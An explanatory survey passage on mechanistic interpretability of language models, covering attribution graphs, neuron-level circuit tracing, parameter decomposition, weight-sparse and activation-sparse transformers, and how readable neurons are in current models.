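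The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute size of each edge and scale the inputs to every node to add up to 1. If "Dallas" provides 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides 50% of the input to "Austin", the path through Texas has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct edge that provides another 10% brings the total influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" to 0.4. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten.

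Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers manually group those with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, one feature in the "Texas" supernode responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part of its meaning matters for this prompt.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the graph for the Dallas prompt. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which make the names of capitals more likely as the next word. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features. The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", as we would expect if the model had memorised the pair.

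The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

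They then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence for an intermediate step. The prompt still contained "Dallas" and didn't mention California, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. The later layers must be able to find the capital of whichever state the features represent. The experiment resembles the interchange interventions on the XOR networks, with the Oakland prompt as the source and the Dallas prompt as the base. Features for places other than US states could also change the answer, but the researchers sometimes had to activate them more strongly.

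The swap doesn't show how much the usual answer depends on the Texas features, because pushing features to negative values is a stronger change than removing them, and the direct connections could provide part of the answer by themselves. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered features fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects before that layer match the graph. This does not guarantee the change in the final answer, so they treat the model's outputs as their most important evidence.

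### Tracing with ordinary neurons

Researchers built tools like transcoders because they believed that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced circuits in Llama-3.1-8B using only the model's own neurons, and found that two choices in earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are.

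The first was to use the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, y in the formula y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b), as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the multiplication by W₂. The activations have a privileged basis, while the output has the same coordinates as the residual stream. A single active neuron changes almost every coordinate of the output, so one important neuron can look like thousands of slightly important coordinates. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs.

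The second was the method for estimating how much each unit matters. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the effect of small changes at several points between a baseline and the real activation. It is noisy in deep models and needs several passes through the network. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs one backward pass and scores each neuron as

score = activation × change in output per unit of activation

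To calculate the second factor, RelP fixes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of the nonlinear function at their values for the current input. Llama's neurons are gated, so each one still multiplies two sums. If the sums are 3x and 2x, the neuron's value is 6x². At x = 1, the value is 6 but its rate of change is 12, so multiplying x by the rate of change gives twice the neuron's value. RelP corrects for this by halving the rate of change at every such product.

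### A hundred neurons for "have" or "has"

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the difference between the scores of the two verbs, then set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured it again. A circuit's faithfulness is

(circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

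where the baseline is the difference when every neuron has its average activation. If the full model gives a difference of 5, the circuit alone gives 4.5 and the baseline is 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced the circuit's own activations with averages and checked that the preference disappeared.

A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests, counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers. Sparse autoencoders did about as well with circuits of similar size.

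These neurons explain how the model chooses between singular and plural, but not the whole sentence completion. The averages came from sentences with the same structure, so neurons outside the circuit could still supply whatever those sentences had in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit also has many connections. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed edges instead, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

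### The neurons for Dallas and Texas

For the capitals task, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their cutoff. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Anthropic found in a different model with different units.

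The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for all six groups except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, produced the capitals of other states. Scaling one neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The questions name only a city, so the model must have worked out the state itself.

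Gentler interventions show that the "Texas" neurons are only part of the explanation. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues automatically sorted the neurons into 64 groups and set the groups to zero one at a time. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group that promotes capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Most other groups had little effect. Because "Austin" was still the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, other neurons must carry some of the same information or provide a shortcut to the answer.

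### Features and neurons compared

| | Anthropic's features | Arora and colleagues' neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Units to choose from | 30 million | About 459,000 |
| Units in use | About 235 active per token | 257 above the cutoff for the Dallas question |
| Extra training | A cross-layer transcoder | None |
| Error terms | Yes | No |
| Attention patterns | Fixed | Fixed |

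The two counts of units in use measure different things, so they don't show which method gives the sparser circuit. Direct comparisons have given different results. Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons in their own research model, after setting weak activations to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that the simplest comparison would keep the tracing method and replace the transcoder with unaltered neurons. Removing weak activations could put neurons at a disadvantage if many small contributions add up. But Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, so their result doesn't show that neurons match Anthropic's method.

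Neurons take much less compute to use than transcoder features because they need no extra training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model similar in size to Llama-3.1-8B, would take about 3,844 hours (160 days) on a single H100 chip. Someone still has to describe the neurons, but Arora and colleagues used existing descriptions that language models had written.

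Neurons are also part of the original model, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error. A transcoder replaces part of the model, so researchers have to check whether the replacement works in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. When they changed activations in both the replacement and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers, so the graph predicts effects on nearby layers better than effects on distant ones.

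Features are probably easier to read than neurons, although neither method provides perfect labels. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un". Another neuron, important for subject-verb agreement, was automatically described as being about the Portuguese word "podem", but its strongest negative activations were on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Such neurons make sense as part of a group on a particular prompt, but we could not work out what the group does from their individual labels.

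People also mislabel features. In Anthropic's study of addition, the researchers first labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct the label because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers. Testing every possible input is impossible for a feature about, say, refusing requests.

### What the graphs leave out

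Fixing the attention patterns removes the most important step from some explanations. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because attention heads attend to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The attribution graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the heads attended to it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B but omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Neuron circuits have the same gap because RelP also fixes the attention patterns.

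Error terms can also hide a step, because they have no incoming edges. In one test, researchers sent Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active features, so they miss the cause when the explanation is that something switched a feature off.

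Grouping features by hand makes the result depend partly on the researchers' judgment. Large transcoders, like large autoencoders, often split one role among many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers need groups to describe such a role, but someone else might group the features differently. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before running the interventions to limit the risk of fitting the groups to the results.

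"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Even for those examples, the explanations cover only a small part of what the model does. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, before any follow-up experiments.

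### Searching for circuits automatically

In 2026, several groups tried to reduce this work. Some still rely on people. For example, human experts derive the final circuits in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to a model that processes images and text. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model, GPT-5 mini, do the grouping. The model described each feature from text that activates it, then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a denser one.

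The test used 100 questions about capitals and transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The automatic method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 graphs and missed it in two. The remaining graph had no such features. GPT-5 mini was given the original question and could easily infer that a Texas group ought to exist, so the score alone is weak evidence. But doubling the activations of the groups the method found made the right answer more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely.

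Patel and colleagues also made graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. In one, the prompt said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model being studied continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests the model was representing a river before it named one. The method was less successful on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

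These searches start from one prompt at a time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly. For each of 10 million prompts, they recorded the five most important neurons in every layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups.

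They then tested the groups on new prompts. To pass, a group had to meet three conditions in at least one layer:

- Removing the group changes the model's prediction substantially.
- Removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers also changes it substantially.
- Keeping the group while removing the other neurons in those layers largely preserves the prediction. (A few neurons that are important on most kinds of text also stay.)

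One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without these neurons it is "crucial". The six layers contain 86,016 neurons. On most prompts ending in "an", the researchers could remove all but these six and four general-purpose neurons with little effect on the prediction.

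Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, because the others compensate. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron disrupts the prediction.

Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Passing means the group explains the contribution of at least one layer, not the whole prediction. On 3.3% of prompts, a single group explained the contribution of twelve or more layers. A language model classified 42.3% of the groups under common phrases, such as "each other", and only 3.7% under retrieving facts or computing.

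The search could have missed many groups, so its low coverage doesn't show that the rest of the model's behaviour needs large numbers of neurons. It assigns each neuron to only one group at a time, although a neuron may belong to several circuits. It also looks only at the last position in the prompt, so if a model recalls Texas while it processes "Dallas", the search can't find the neurons responsible.

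## Networks whose weights are split up or made sparse

Attribution graphs and neuron circuits follow activations through a model, but both leave out how the attention layers select which tokens to take information from. Some researchers study the weights instead. One approach splits a trained network's weights into parts that each do one job. Another trains a new network in which almost every weight is zero, leaving few connections to interpret.

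### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector. They look for a set of shorter vectors, called parameter components, that meets three conditions:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
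- Simplicity: each component involves few layers, and few directions within each layer.

Without the first condition, the components could describe a different network that gives the same outputs. Without the third, the whole network could count as one component. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One component could contain all of those weights. Deleting that component should change the output when the network uses this fact and have no effect otherwise.

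Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component of the network's weights contributes to the output for an input. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's output. The method is hard to scale up. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the gradient estimates can be poor, and someone has to choose k in advance.

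### Testing whether an input needs a part

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) split each weight matrix separately into parts of the form UVᵀ. Each part takes the dot product of the input with one direction, V, and multiplies another direction, U, by the result. If V = (1, −1) and U = (2, 3), the input (3, 1) gives a dot product of 3 − 1 = 2, so the part's output is 2 · (2, 3) = (4, 6). A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

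An input doesn't need a part if we can turn the part down by any amount, alone or together with other unneeded parts, without changing the output. To train the parts, Bushnaq and colleagues use small extra networks that predict each part's importance g, between 0 and 1, for the current input. They then multiply the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 gets a random strength. Training penalises any change in the network's output and any importance above zero, and it keeps the sum of the parts close to the original matrix.

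The pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, shows how the test works. Its natural parts are the five columns of its matrix, each of which gives one feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the reading for its neighbour, feature 2, is 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. Halving column 2 makes this 0.155 − 0.309, which the ReLU changes to zero, so the output stays the same. Halving column 1 does change the output, because the network uses that column twice, once to store the feature and once to read it. Feature 1's reading falls from 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 to 0.25 − 0.309, which the ReLU changes to zero.

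Setting parts to random strengths also reveals parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both would seem unneeded if we only deleted all the unneeded parts together. Turning down just one changes the output, so both count as needed under the random test.

### Toy networks with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 parts for the pentagon network. Five of them matched the five columns almost exactly, and the rest shrank to nearly zero. The attribution-based method had also found the columns, but made them about 10% too short.

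They then inserted an identity matrix between storing and reading. This matrix passes the hidden vector on unchanged. A transcoder trained on this step could find ever narrower features as its dictionary grew. The new method found only two parts, the smallest number that can add up to a two-dimensional identity matrix.

In the harder case of the 50-neuron network that handles 100 features, the method found 100 parts in the input matrix, one for each feature and each using several neurons. In the output matrix, it found 50 parts that always acted together, so they amount to one large part. The attribution-based method had split the output matrix into 100 parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues think was a mistake caused by a badly chosen k. They hadn't been sure of the right answer beforehand, so this is a weaker test than the pentagon.

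The result also depended on how heavily training penalised importance. When the penalty was too low, a single feature needed many parts of the input matrix, and when it was too high, the output matrix again broke up into roughly 100 parts. Researchers can tune the penalty on a toy network until they get the expected answer, but they don't know what answer to expect for a language model.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

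Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides trying random strengths for the unneeded parts, it adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the strengths that do the most damage. It also penalises parts that many inputs need, because otherwise one part can combine two unrelated jobs, such as one for positive readings and another for negative ones.

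The model used about 10,000 parts in total and an average of 205 at each position in the text. The researchers measured how well it predicted text with these parts in place of its weights:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
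| Unneeded parts deleted | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the needed parts, the model predicts text no better than the original did after 12% of its training, even though the losses look close. The decomposition also withstands only a weak adversary. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary had moved the model's predictions a moderate distance from the original ones (a KL divergence of 0.83). After 160 steps the divergence was 25, which means the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible adversary, but it isn't clear how strong an adversary it should withstand.

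A larger dictionary gives a transcoder more features, but when the researchers varied the number of available parts over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above). The parts also preserved more of the model's performance than equally sparse transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objective, so it may have come from the objective rather than from splitting the weights.

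The method works on attention layers too. In the model's second layer, one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix together make the model attend to the last few tokens. This pair spans several attention heads, and removing its contribution stops all of them from attending to recent tokens.

Researchers can also edit a part directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes to, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

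### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts responsible for this prediction, both with and without an adversary. Without an adversary, the set only has to predict "her" when they delete all the other parts. Six parts were enough, and they form two readable paths. One carries the information that a princess is female forward to the word "lost". The other detects that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun might follow. With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

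When an adversary could turn some of the deleted parts back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because other parts of the model promote other words and the six parts can't counteract them. The search with an adversary gave a set of 150 parts, for which an adversary could reduce the probability only to 0.443. This larger set also contains the two paths, but nobody has explained what all its other parts do.

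A second prompt shows how deleting everything outside a circuit can hide the importance of a step within it. The model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", and it gives the right bracket a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed the circuit's second-layer attention outputs from the full model, this probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs after deleting everything outside the circuit, it stayed close to 1.

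This is a reason to be careful with other small circuits. Arora and colleagues tested their neurons for "have" and "has" by setting all the other neurons to their averages at once. Their reverse test showed that the circuit matters, but didn't rule out that the other neurons matter too. However, they picked neurons by an attribution score, which leaves less room for a combination that works by chance than searching directly for any small set that gives the right answer.

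### Training with most weights at zero

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report the company's attempt to train models without such a web. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduce the share they keep over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

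A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates. The zero weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make most of them nonzero.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that can do it while everything outside the circuit is held at its average activation. A circuit's nodes are very small units, such as a neuron or one coordinate of an attention head's key, and its edges are single nonzero weights.

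In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position in the text attends to the opening mark.
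3. The same head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last position. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

For example, suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other positions. The head then puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 20) = 88% of its attention on the mark. If the second neuron is 1 at a double mark, −1 at a single mark and 0 everywhere else, the head outputs 0.88 for a double mark and −0.88 for a single one.

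We can read each weight in this circuit because we know what both of its ends represent. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine edges, so someone might be able to find such a circuit without knowing the task. Some of this circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

In another circuit, a model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which led to the prediction that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

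*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights across all the training text, rather than chosen circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as a 70-million-parameter Pythia. This qualifies the claim that single weights are misleading, but only for networks trained to have very few nonzero weights.

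### What sparsity costs

The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense models, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

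Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

### Pruning can invent a circuit

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeats the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. It confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but gives several reasons to distrust those circuits.

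In one test, the pruned model had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which makes no sense as a continuation. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In the pruned model, one node indicated whether a sentence was a question, which it didn't do in the original.

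Another task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it mostly relied on the first person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on these prompts, which means they relied on the second person's gender.

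The replication replaced the values of deleted nodes with zero, while Gao and colleagues used their averages, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. The post attributes the problem to the pruning program, not sparse training itself. In the comments, a researcher who works on splitting weights recommends ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets instead of everything at once, as with the princess prompt.

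### A network whose features are known

Korznikov, whose team had tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data, later built a language model for testing them. The model, described in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), has sparse activations rather than sparse weights. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but at each position in the text the layer keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The model was trained on short children's stories.

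These neurons are much easier to describe than ordinary ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and used them to judge which passages activated each neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally well, 67% for neurons in a dense model of the same width, and 50% for guessing.

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability when all other neurons are set to zero. The early neurons respond to words such as "something", to named characters and to hunger, and the later ones promote verbs and then "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value makes "eat" less likely and "spin" and "wonder" more likely. Removing all 11 neurons still leaves 20% of the original probability, so other neurons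 can partly produce the prediction. The circuit was also found by setting all other neurons to zero at once, so it may be incomplete in the same way as the six parts for the princess.

The model is mainly useful for testing other methods. Each MLP layer's output is a sum of at most eight known directions, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, gave both the correct number of features, and compared each true direction with the closest learned one. The autoencoder averaged 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match and the closest of 8,192 random directions would average about 0.24. The transcoder still scored higher when the researchers changed the type and amount of sparsity.

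The result supports using transcoders in attribution graphs, but a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A layer built like this one is also unusually favourable to both methods, so their features may be further from the true ones in an ordinary model, if such a model has a true set.

### From sparse networks to dense ones

A readable sparse model is most useful if it helps explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to the signal for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. These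 results suggest that the dense model represents the same properties, but it could still compute them with a different circuit.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. They measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when each sparse neuron was on. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity of one dense neuron. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

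A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it had combined. The similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons, so the mixing wasn't entirely arbitrary.

This is some of the clearest evidence that representing many features with fewer neurons produces polysemantic neurons in a network that processes language. But the dense layer had to reproduce 8,192 existing features. A dense model trained directly on text has no such constraint, so with fewer neurons it might learn broader features instead of mixing the same narrow ones together.

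## How readable neurons are in current language models

In 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons of ordinary language models and found them much easier to read than most researchers had assumed.

### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give three reasons researchers moved away from neurons. A neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

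In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early warning that a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, describing an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. They listed the sentences that most activated a single neuron in one collection of text and saw a clear theme. When they repeated this with a different collection, they often saw an equally clear but unrelated theme.

Suppose a neuron's activation goes up with dates, with music and with apologies. News reports contain many dates and few apologies, so the ten strongest examples from the news might all contain dates. In novels, the ten strongest might all contain apologies. Each list would wrongly suggest that the neuron has one meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English. Their "neurons" were coordinates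 of the embeddings, not MLP neurons. They saw the same effect with weighted combinations of coordinates, so studying directions doesn't avoid the problem.

In 2023, a team at OpenAI tried to describe neurons automatically. For each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 read some of the text that activated the neuron most and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score measured how closely the guesses followed the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure.

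Both results are now dated. GPT-2 XL was released in 2019, and a low score could mean either that a neuron had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 had missed it. The tools soon improved, and in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues published descriptions of all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a small language model to write the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated tests.

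Many researchers still expected individual neurons to have several meanings. In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues assumed that such polysemantic neurons were common and used several AI agents to describe each of a neuron's meanings separately.

### Three meanings of "readable"

People who call neurons readable may mean any of three things:

- Few neurons matter for any one input.
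- A short description is enough to say what a neuron does.
- Someone can explain how the neurons together compute an answer.

The small networks from earlier sections show that being able to describe individual neurons and being able to explain the network's computation don't always go together. Both neurons in the network that computes XOR by counting have short descriptions, but those descriptions fit the OR and AND versions equally well, so they don't explain what the network computes. Researchers can explain how the pizza networks do modular addition, although each neuron's weights look arbitrary and many neurons contribute to every answer.

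Having few active neurons doesn't guarantee short descriptions either. Bricken and colleagues trained models whose neurons typically activated one at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

Tigges and colleagues tested how many neuron activations they could remove from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Together, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence on later layers when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

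A 2.9% rise in loss may not be small. In the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into parts, a 4.8% rise meant the model predicted text only as well as it had after 27% of its training. That model was far smaller, so the comparison is rough. An average can also hide rare failures. If the loss rose by 10 on one token in 10,000 and stayed the same on all others, the average would rise by only 0.001.

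In a reply posted in late November 2026, inneratom-ai points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched. This "shared" expert processes every token, and counting its neurons raises the share the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including the shared expert's, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%.

They then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, which here means every neuron helps process every token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

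| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the rise comes from larger models having more layers. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number needed per layer went up about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. Larger models also predict text better, so the 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute increase in loss. A model with a loss of 3 can increase by 0.087, while a model with a loss of 2 can increase by 0.058. To stay within the limit, the larger model may have to preserve fine distinctions that the smaller one never learned.

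Even with these allowances, 286,000 neurons is far too many for a person to read. Reading their descriptions for a single token, at ten seconds each, would take 33 days without a break. The falling share shows that larger models use their neurons more selectively, but it doesn't make any one prediction easier to explain.

The study also raises a problem with how researchers measure selectivity in mixture-of-experts models. The neurons in an expert often look very selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But an expert receives only the tokens the router sends it. If the router sent an expert only numbers, every neuron in it would seem to respond only to numbers.

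To check this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models using k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping. The researchers haven't yet run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied. They caution that its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing, so the same explanation may not apply.

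### How many jobs a neuron has

Most of these models have gated neurons. A typical one computes

activation = SiLU(g) · u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g is well above zero, the gate is open and the activation takes the sign of u. If g is 2, for example, SiLU(g) is 1.76, so the activation is 5.3 when u is 3 and −5.3 when u is −3. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a multiple of −w.

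Cammarata therefore counts the two signs separately and calls them the neuron's poles. He preliminarily estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open dense model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

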